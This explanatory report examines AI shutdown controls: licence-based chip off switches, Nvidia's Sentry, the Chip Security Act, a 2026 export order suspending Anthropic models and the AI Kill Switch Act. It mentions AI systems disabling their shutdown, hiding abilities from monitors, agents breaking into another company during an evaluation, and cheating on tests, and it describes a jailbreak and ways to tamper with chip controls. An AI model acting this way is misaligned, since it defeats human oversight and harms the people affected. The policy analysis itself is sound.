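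Even a perfect switch depends on the steps before it. Suppose monitors catch a dangerous agent in time in 90% of cases, staff decide to act in time in 90% of those, and the switch fails 5% of the time. The whole sequence then works in 77% of cases. Monthly tests of the switch would raise this to 81%, while raising both earlier steps to 99% without improving the switch would raise it to 93%. These percentages are invented, but they show why a company should test the whole response and not just the switch.

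All these figures describe faults that arise by chance. If an AI system deliberately disabled its own shutdown control, the average would be meaningless, because the control would fail exactly when people needed it.

### Reactors and trading systems

For decades, nuclear engineers have designed many reactors so that a power failure shuts them down. Electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, and when the current stops, the rods fall in and end the chain reaction within a few seconds. AI data centres, by contrast, have batteries, generators and recovery software to keep the system running when something fails. Credentials that expire unless a person renews them are one of the few AI controls that, like the control rods, take effect by default.

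Reactor shutdown systems have nevertheless failed. On 25 February 1983, an automatic shutdown signal at the Salem plant in New Jersey failed to open either of the two breakers that should have cut the current. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later. Investigators then discovered that the automatic system had also failed three days earlier, which nobody had noticed because an operator had pressed the manual button at almost the same moment. Both breakers contained the same type of poorly maintained part, so having a second breaker gave little protection if the first failed. The US regulator later required plants with this design to add a different automatic way to open the breakers.

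A nuclear reactor's fuel also keeps producing heat after shutdown and needs cooling for a long time. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down correctly when the earthquake struck, but three of them melted down after the tsunami disabled their cooling. An AI agent's unfinished payments and scheduled programs are a much smaller problem, but they too need attention after a successful shutdown.

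Automated trading is a closer comparison, because it also involves stopping software that acts on other companies' systems. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American firm Knight Capital made millions of unintended trades in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $440 million. Before the market opened, Knight's system had sent staff 97 automatic emails about an error, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing new software from the servers where it was working properly, which increased the losses. Like OpenAI, Knight had warnings that nobody recognised in time. It also lacked a rehearsed procedure for stopping the system before diagnosing the fault.

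European rules require firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders, though it does not reverse completed trades. This is a realistic model for an AI agent that can spend money. Its operator can promise to stop further instructions and withdraw pending ones, but it needs the other party's help to recover a completed payment.

Regulators require nuclear operators to test their shutdown equipment on a fixed schedule and report serious failures. No leading AI developer appears to publish comparable results for its own shutdown controls. Developers publish long reports on how their models behave in safety tests, but these usually omit how long the last copy took to stop after a stop command, and in what share of drills some copies kept running. OpenAI's account of the July incident is unusually detailed about when staff noticed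 and responded, but a failure rate can't be calculated from a single emergency.

Many companies that use agents have not tested a way to switch them off. ITPro reports that in a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, 79% said their organisation had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had predicted. Kiteworks sells data-security software, so it benefits from alarming results. Some of the untested controls would presumably work, though how many is unknown.

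Independent testers could check this by placing a harmless agent in a company's systems, having it break a rule at night without warning, and timing how long the company takes to stop the agent's last program. Gulf News suggests that such tests should also cover recovery, since staff who restart a system too early may revive unresolved problems. Testing a complete stop of a commercial model is harder because it would interrupt service for every customer. A developer could instead stop one region at a time while the others took over its work. This would reveal most broken controls, but not faults that appear only when all regions have to stop simultaneously.

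## Could AI chips carry their own off switch?

As far as outsiders can tell, no AI chip on sale has a switch that lets anyone but its owner turn it off, but engineers have designed such switches. In the most credible designs, a chip stops unless an outside authority keeps renewing its licence. This could stop machines whose owners refuse to cooperate, which a company's controls over its own systems cannot do. However, a licence that is safe for lawful users would take a day or more to run out, and replacing the chips already in use with ones that have the switch would take years.

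A model's weights are easy to copy, but only a few factories can make advanced chips, and large collections of them use so much power that they are hard to hide. In 2024, Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that governments could therefore regulate AI through chips. They discussed chips that a regulator could disable remotely, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, quotes them as calling such enforcement "highly speculative" and "unproven". Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and still put off switches among those that are technically plausible but have no working prototype.

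### Stop commands and expiring licences

In the simplest design, the manufacturer or a government sends a remote command that shuts the chip down. An owner who wants the chip to keep running can block the command, because the owner controls the chip's network connection. James Petrie and three colleagues conclude in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) that an expiring licence is the only reliable remote off switch. Blocking the renewal gains the owner nothing, because the chip stops without it. Credentials that expire unless a person renews them work on the same principle.

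*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives a detailed design that includes licensing. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, each controlling an essential function, such as routing data between parts of the chip.

1. When the chip powers up, every block has an allowance of zero and does not perform its function.
2. Each block generates a long random number, which the owner passes on to the licensing authority.
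3. The authority signs the number with a secret key and returns it as a licence.
4. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed number of operations to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit. When none are left, the block stops working and the chip's calculations go wrong.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use only about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in Nvidia's H100 AI chip.

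The allowance counts operations, not days, so a "30-day licence" would last 60 days on a chip running at half speed. The allowance also drops to zero whenever the chip loses power. An authority that refused to renew a licence could therefore end it early if it were able to interrupt the chip's power briefly. But after an ordinary blackout, a data centre could not restart its chips until it had reached the licensing service.

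A gentler version, "offline licensing", comes from a RAND report that *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes as the most comprehensive on the subject. Under this scheme, Ansari explains, a chip without a valid licence falls to 1% of its normal performance. Intel has sold a similar system, which makes customers pay to unlock features already built into a processor. But 100,000 chips at 1% can still do as much arithmetic as 1,000 at full speed, so offline licensing would slow an AI system down without stopping it.

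*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes licences as a "pause button" for large training runs. Each chip would receive a budget of calculations and, after using it up, would need permission to continue. People could carry the requests and licences by hand, which would suit a data centre with no outside connection.

### How long should a licence last?

A shorter licence lets the authority stop a dangerous system sooner, but it also makes lawful users more dependent on the licensing service. Suppose chips renew a licence only when it runs out. If the authority decides at a random moment to refuse further renewals, a chip keeps running for half the licence period on average and the full period at most. For a 30-day licence, those figures are 15 and 30 days.

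Suppose the licensing service fails for a time *D*, and the chips' renewal dates are evenly spread. If *D* is shorter than *T*, a fraction *D*/*T* of the chips have stopped by the end of the failure, and the average chip has lost *D*²/(2*T*) of working time. If *D* is longer, every chip stops, and the average loss is *D* − *T*/2. The table shows the results for a six-hour failure, about as long as Google's London outage.

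| Licence length | Average time a refused chip keeps running | Lawful chips stopped by a six-hour failure | Average working time lost per lawful chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 days | 0.8% | 1.5 minutes |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 3.6% | 6 minutes |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 25% | 45 minutes |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 100% | 5.5 hours |

Even the first row understates the disruption, because one stopped chip can hold up a whole training run, and 0.8% of the chips in a 10,000-chip run is about 80.

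Early renewal would prevent this. If every chip renewed halfway through its licence, no failure shorter than *T*/2 would stop any lawful chip. But a chip that was refused renewal would then keep running for at least *T*/2, and for three-quarters of *T* on average. No new licence arrives after either a refusal or a broken connection, so any margin that protects lawful users from a failure gives a dangerous system the same amount of time.

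The longest cloud outages described earlier lasted about 22 hours, so lawful users would need a margin of roughly a day. Petrie recommends licences that last for days. A licence that long would expire too late to prevent the theft of a model, which can take less than an hour. It would be more useful against a system that people had already failed to stop for days by other means.

An authority using the switch must also know which chips to stop, because each licence covers a chip, not the model running on it. If an AI system broke into a company's servers, it would run on chips whose lawful owner was still renewing their licences. If the authority could not find those servers, it would have to refuse everyone's renewals. Petrie suggests that later designs could license only particular model weights or approved kinds of work, but this is an idea for future research.

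### Checking where a chip is

A location check uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server in a known place sends the chip a random challenge, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the round trip. If the round trip takes time *t*, the chip is at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Shanghai could not reply to a server in Singapore in under 25 milliseconds. Owners can delay a reply to make a chip seem further away, but they cannot make it seem closer unless they extract its key and use it on another machine.

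Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide service would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that Nvidia had already developed such a service, in the form of an optional software update that measures communication delays to the company's servers. Each Nvidia data-centre chip contains a digital certificate from the factory, which the software uses to sign the measurements, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*.

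Nvidia's software cannot disable a chip, and customers could decline to install it when it launched, as Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says the software covers more than 100,000 chips and notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for refusing.

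If people lost control of an AI system, location records would at least show which buildings held chips that might be running it, and officials could then cut the power there. Designers could also combine the two ideas by making chips stop working whenever nobody could verify their location.

### Limiting how chips link together

Another proposal would restrict the connections between chips, so that nobody could combine them into a cluster large enough to train an advanced model. In the version that RAND calls "fixed set", chips could exchange data quickly only within an approved group. Ansari mentions a proposed limit of one gigabyte per second outside the group. Conventional training requires chips to exchange updates constantly, and sending a terabyte of updates at that rate would take about 17 minutes.

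Developers are finding ways to train with much less communication. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. The limit would probably become less effective over time, though these results don't prove that it would fail for the largest models, since Kimi K3 has 280 times as many parameters. Ansari found no published calculation of a limit that would prevent such training without hindering legitimate scientific computing.

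Even a perfect limit would do little to stop a trained model, because an approved group would almost certainly be larger than the one or two servers needed to run it.

### What today's chips contain

Several components of a licensing system are already on the market, because cloud companies use them to protect their customers' data.

| Component | In chips on sale? | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
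| Secret key fused into the chip, and a check that its built-in software is genuine | Yes, in Nvidia's H100 | Proven resistance to an owner with a laboratory |
| Counters that record calculations and data transfers | Yes, in the H100 | Protection from tampering, since Nvidia built them for debugging |
| Location check | Yes, with added software | A way to check chips whose owners do not cooperate |
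| Licence that stops the chip when it expires | No | A working prototype |
| Limit on fast links outside an approved group | No | A chip designed to enforce it |
| Remote disable command | No, according to Nvidia | A way to reach a chip whose owner blocks the signal |

Petrie had earlier proposed a quicker version that would use the security hardware already in chips and add licensing through firmware, the basic software that controls a chip. It would be less secure because an attacker might need to defeat only one mechanism.

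### Tampering and stolen keys

A chip's owner can take it to a laboratory, disrupt its power supply at chosen moments, or edit its circuits with an ion beam. Petrie's main concern is a secret project with a billion dollars trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips. He argues that having thousands of blocks reverses the advantage attackers usually get from needing to find only one weakness. If an attacker can disable a block without damaging the chip 99.9% of the time, the chance of succeeding with all 10,000 blocks is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

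This assumes that each block has to be defeated separately. If all the blocks share a design, one mistake in it could open all of them, just as one mistake disabled both generator controllers in London. Petrie therefore recommends putting several kinds of block in each chip, including some that do not use cryptography. This is sensible, but nobody has built such a chip or invited specialists to break it.

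Intel's SGX, a similar technology, was supposed to protect data inside a processor even from the computer's owner, but Ansari lists a series of attacks that defeated it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that mechanisms able to resist a determined adversary may be difficult to design. Ansari thinks chips that reveal tampering, as seals do for nuclear inspectors, are a more realistic goal. Such chips could deter a government that expects inspections, but they would help less in an emergency because inspectors might arrive after the harm was done.

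Attackers could also target the licensing authority instead of the chips. They could steal its secret keys and issue themselves unlimited licences, or destroy every copy of the keys so that no chip could renew its licence and all of them would eventually stop for good. Keeping more backups makes destruction less likely but theft easier. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several independent parties to approve each use. This would limit the damage from a single theft but make routine renewals slower and more likely to fail.

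### Nvidia's objections

In August 2025, Nvidia opposed such switches in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, in which its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., wrote that the company's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He called such controls a gift to hackers and compared them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake. He also noted that hospitals use Nvidia's chips in scanners and airports use them in radar systems.

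Reber's main historical example was the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993 and that let officials read protected messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it. The comparison is only partly fair, because a licence gives nobody access to a user's data, and the chip in Petrie's main design contains no secret to steal. A law could also exempt scanners and radar by covering only data-centre chips. But Reber's warning about a single point of failure applies to the licensing authority, whose keys could disable a large part of the world's computing.

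The statement was also a response to pressure from China. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a news report that China's cyber regulator had just summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip sold there, and said that US experts had revealed ways to track Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied it and published Reber's post in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. A real switch controlled from Washington would presumably cause more trouble than the suspicion of one did.

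Customers abroad might then buy other chips. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls that after Congress tightened controls on American satellites in 1998, foreign manufacturers began advertising satellites without American parts. He adds that the Chinese company Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. The satellite example is a good warning, but Huawei's growth is weak evidence about the effect of off switches, because American export controls already kept Nvidia's best chips out of China. Still, an American licensing system would not cover Huawei's chips.

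Sharing control could reassure other countries, since no single government could then shut down chips abroad. Petrie and his colleagues suggest requiring approval from all or most of a group of governments. Ansari notes that nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail, and governments might not agree quickly enough in an emergency.

### Sentry

On 28 September 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced Sentry, a product that many headlines called a kill switch. Sentry runs on the BlueField-4, a separate processor that handles a server's network traffic. It inspects what passes between an agent, the model and outside services, and can cut the agent off if the agent breaks the operator's rules. Business Today's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to keep AI agents within boundaries* reports Nvidia's claim that the cutoff takes milliseconds.

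Sentry runs on a different processor from the agents, so it should keep working even if an agent escapes its software restrictions or takes over the main machine. That is an advantage over a monitor on the same computer as the agent. But Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* points out that Sentry still has to recognise harmful behaviour, and that the operator decides what it forbids. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* found few details behind the claim about milliseconds, and Sentry was available only on Nvidia's own servers.

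Sentry gives the company running an agent an extra control. It does not contradict Reber's statement, because Nvidia opposes switches that outsiders can use without the owner's consent, and Sentry has none. Sentry has no effect on a copy of a model running on a server without it.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to passing a law on security mechanisms in exported AI chips, mainly to prevent smuggling to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Anonymous sources told Eastland that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott became the last lawmaker to approve adding it to the annual defence bill (*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). The act was not yet law at that point, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

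The Act would not create an off switch. The most detailed public text is the *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Michigan congressman Huizenga proposed in June. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require ways of verifying that exported chips have not been diverted, such as inspections, signed declarations or location checks. The amendment specifies that it does not direct the department to require a kill switch or any other mechanism that hinders a chip's functions. It also exempts chips in the United States, where many of the leading AI companies run their models. The final version may differ, though Eastland's sources described the changes as minimal.

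The industry has disagreed about whether even location checks are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not comment, and Foster had nothing in writing. Less than three weeks later, however, Nvidia decided to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers, which supports his account.

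Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections would be optional and "periodic", so an owner who knew the date could move chips in advance. She also calculates that stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until four years after the Act passes. She says she has no legal training, but the text of Huizenga's bill supports both points.

### Chips already sold

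If Congress required off switches, most chips would still not have them for years. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that deploying them widely enough would take another four years. If work began in January 2027, deployment would reach that level between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034.

Coverage might grow faster when measured by computing power. Petrie cites research that found the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was doubling every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had a switch, chips without one would provide half of the total after ten months, a quarter after 20 months and about 4% after four years. This would limit an AI system that needed a large share of the world's computing power.

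But the older chips would remain without a switch until they wore out or their owners scrapped them. A firmware update could add a weaker switch to some of them, but only if their owners installed it. An AI system that needed only one or two servers would still have many places to run.

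## Can a government order an AI system to be shut down?

A government can order a company to withdraw an AI model, and the US government effectively did so in June 2026. Anthropic disabled its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide within hours of receiving a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter worked because Anthropic obeyed it and could still switch the models off. Congress has not passed a law written for an AI system that is out of control, and the main bill on the subject might not cover an incident like OpenAI's in July.

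### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, has strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to senior officials.

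According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving access to either model to any foreign national in the United States or abroad, including the company's own foreign employees. News Times (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, adds that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

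Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, Americans included. Its other models stayed available.

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that a second letter, on 26 June, allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. The department withdrew all the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models.

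The two sides still disagree about whether there was an emergency. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak gave users something like a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. Anthropic tested eight other models, some of them much weaker, and says that all of them could produce the same exploit. Anthropic has an interest in that result, but it named the models, so outsiders could check. If Anthropic is right, the suspension removed very little capability, because anyone who wanted the exploit could still get it from another model.

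According to CEPA, a research organisation in Washington, the models were off within 24 hours of Amazon's complaint. This is one encouraging sign for people worried about loss of control, because a government can evidently act within a day when it knows which model to stop and which company runs it.

But the danger in June was that people would misuse the model. The model was not resisting anyone, and no copies were running on machines that Anthropic could not reach. The order did not require Anthropic to stop running the model. The weights stayed on the servers, and nothing in the published terms prevented the company's American staff from using them. Anthropic withdrew a service, which is one of the easiest of the five meanings of "off" to achieve and to reverse.

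### An export control used as an off switch

The Commerce Department had sent an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for certain exports, effective immediately. The department has often used such letters to block sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

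Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds in the letter. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Neither provision was obviously written to cover ordinary chatbot use by, for example, a programmer in Canada.

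The main doubt is whether using a model counts as exporting it. A user exchanges text with the model, but the weights stay on the company's servers. Mayer Brown cites three opinions issued between 2009 and 2014 in which the department said that remote access to cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law. The bill would have been unnecessary if the law already covered remote access.

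The government could answer that a foreign company with access to a model can copy some of its abilities by asking it an enormous number of questions and training a new model on the answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument unconvincing. The rule that treats showing technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export does not apply to object code, the form of a program that a machine runs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the original source code from it. If that possibility does not make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make a chatbot's answers one.

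No court has settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company whose Canadian developers had lost access, sued on 23 June. It dropped the case after the government withdrew the order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). The department could therefore send a similar letter, and the recipient would again have to obey at once or risk prosecution while judges decided whether the letter was lawful.

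Even if it is lawful, export control is a poor way to stop a dangerous AI system, because it restricts who can access a model but does not require the model to be turned off. The worldwide shutdown was a side effect of Anthropic's inability to tell Americans from foreigners. The June order gives AI companies a strong reason to start checking nationality. If they do, the next such letter would leave the model running for American users. It would also not stop an American company's agent from misbehaving in an American data centre.

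### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. A copy of the bill on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, a week before OpenAI itself connected its agents to the intrusion. These dates don't support concerns, reported in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to that one incident. Lieu has also named Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models as a reason for the bill, according to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026).

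The House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. If renting one AI chip costs $2.50 an hour, that sum pays for 40 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for about five and a half months. The act applies only if the company also offers the technology to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It exempts purely personal, academic and non-commercial uses.

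A covered company would have to be able to do four things:

- stop inference
- end users' access
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use
- shut the system down completely

The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules within 90 days. It would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the services that depend on it to an older version. The company would carry out any order itself. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the government would get no direct access to the company's servers and no shutdown switch of its own.

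The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

1. Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
2. The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
3. The system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
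4. The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would then have to preserve the weights and logs, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied, and officials would check its compliance. The order would suspend the system rather than delete it, but the bill contains no special requirement to guard the stored weights.

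The second trigger would come too late for many people. The others could arise before anyone was hurt, but they are very broad. Read literally, the fourth might cover a common nuisance, such as a coding agent that ignores an instruction and cheats on a test. A company would have to report each covered incident within 15 days, so the department might receive thousands of trivial reports, or companies might decide for themselves which incidents to leave out.

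Fifteen days is also a long time in an emergency, since someone can steal a model's weights in less than an hour. The federal government would rarely be the first to act under this bill. In practice, the bill would be useful because it would make companies build the controls beforehand and let the government overrule a company that refuses to use them.

The bill would require companies to maintain a shutdown capability but not to test it, though the detailed rules might add that requirement. Officials would verify a shutdown only after ordering one. Mandatory monthly drills would probably improve safety more than larger fines.

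The maximum fine is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the larger fine would be roughly 15 times its daily revenue. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, it would be only about 15% of daily revenue, and the company might be willing to pay that for a few days. But the government could also ask a federal court to intervene, and executives who disobeyed a judge could be held in contempt.

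A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the model would stay off in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill offers more recourse than Anthropic had in June, but it sets no deadline for the court and no expiry date for an order.

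### Models and incidents the bill might miss

The Hugging Face incident is an awkward test for the bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. One of the models involved was a system that OpenAI had not released. The bill applies to companies that make "such technology" available to third parties. If "such technology" refers to each model separately, the bill doesn't cover a model that only the developer's own staff use, however capable it is. If it refers to the whole class of expensive AI systems, the bill covers OpenAI because it sells other models, and the unreleased model is covered too.

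The revenue test has the same ambiguity. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If each model has to earn $500 million in the previous calendar year, every new model would be exempt for at least its first months on the market, when people know least about how it behaves. Congress presumably didn't intend this, and the department could correct it by rule. But a start-up whose first powerful model had earned little would be exempt on either reading.

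The second difficulty is that all four triggers exclude anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Some exclusion is sensible because researchers deliberately try to provoke models into resisting shutdown, and they would soon stop if each success could lead to a government order. But OpenAI's agents were in an evaluation when they broke into another company's systems. The government could argue that the intrusion took place outside the test, since the bill defines red-teaming as work in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that the bill doesn't define "other structured testing" that way. Congress could remove the doubt by exempting a test only while its effects stay inside the test.

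The gap is wider for models whose weights anyone can download. Clearer drafting would not close it, because the developer cannot stop copies running on other people's computers. The bill also leaves out developers that publish weights without offering a hosted service. The department would have to consider how companies release their weights when it updates the definitions, so it could extend the duties to more developers, but they would still be unable to shut down downloaded copies. A fine from Homeland Security would also have little effect on Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that released the weights of Kimi K3.

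The June suspension would not have met the conditions for an order either. A model that a user tricks into finding software flaws is not pursuing its own goal, and nobody reported any deaths or large losses. A future administration would have to use export law again to withdraw a model for the same reason, and the bill would leave that power unchanged.

### What European law allows

The EU already has a power of this kind. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. The Act will also require that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants,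 can interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The procedure is fairer to companies than the June letter and probably slower. The Commission can evaluate a model and open a dialogue with its provider before it demands anything. The provider normally gets at least ten working days to give its views, although officials can skip this step when a case is too urgent to wait.

The Commission's power concerns the European market, so an American company could comply by blocking European users while the model kept running in Virginia. According to the Act's preamble, the obligations on models also do not apply to a model used purely for internal work that is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. The EU, too, could therefore have difficulty acting against a dangerous model that its developer had not yet released.

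| | June 2026 order | AI Kill Switch Act | EU AI Act, Article 93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | US Commerce Department | US Secretary of Homeland Security | European Commission |
| Main ground | Risk that foreign military intelligence gains from the model | One of four kinds of incident has occurred | Breach of the rules, or a serious risk across the EU |
| What it can stop | Access by foreign nationals | Access, inference or the whole system | Availability in the EU |
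| Penalty | Civil and criminal | Up to $20 million a day | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| Status | Withdrawn on 30 June | In committee on 26 November | In force |

In the UK, an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, known as new clause 12, would let the government shut down data centres. In an emergency, officials would not have to know which model was responsible or rely on the cooperation of its developer, who may be in another country. But every other customer in the building would lose service too, and the government could shut down only data centres in the UK, so a model that also runs in other countries would keep running there.

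The bill that the amendment would change would already regulate large data centres. The version the government introduced in November 2025 would also let ministers give regulated companies directions to protect national security. Such a direction might be enough to close a site, even without the amendment.

British ministers also have a much older and blunter power under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. In an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare, they can make temporary regulations that allow officials to confiscate or destroy property. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. The nearest American equivalent, a wartime amendment to the Communications Act, lets the president close facilities for wire communication after proclaiming a state or threat of war. Congress passed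 it in 1942 with telephones and telegraphs in mind, and nobody knows whether a court would apply it to an AI data centre.

### Who should hold the switch?

Lieu argues that the bill is needed because AI companies have no legal duty to keep a way of shutting down their systems, even as those systems begin to move money and operate machinery. Moran presents the bill as a matter of stewardship and says AI should keep advancing. Another argument for the bill is that a government order moves the decision from the company, which loses money by switching off its own product, to someone who does not. The order also gives the company an excuse to offer its customers.

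Even while it objected to the June order, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. A few days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power, informed by third-party assessments and with protection against political favouritism (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Rozenshtein concludes that Congress has to set the standards if Washington wants to switch models on and off.

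Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, doubts that the government could use such a power quickly enough to stop an intrusion. He thinks it "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways". He told Reason that companies might also do just enough to satisfy the regulator and stop competing on safety. His point about speed is sound for an attack in progress, but it matters less for a system that companies have failed to stop for days. His point about competition is speculative, since companies can exceed a minimum standard for shutdown as easily as they can exceed one for fire exits.

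The fear of misuse deserves more weight, because the people who would control the switch have already been in court over their treatment of an AI company. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California called the designation "unlawful retaliation". In a related case, however, a divided appeals court in Washington allowed the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic's models, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order when it came.

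None of this proves the June order was a punishment. Amazon, which raised the alarm, is a major investor in Anthropic and had no evident reason to harm it. But nobody outside the government could check the decision at the time. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed it and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026). Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out that only ten days before the order, the White House had chosen a voluntary system for reviewing new models and ruled out compulsory licensing. Companies that had planned around that policy learned that a single letter could override it. Fortune (2026) listed the chance of another such order among the obstacles to Anthropic's plan to go public.

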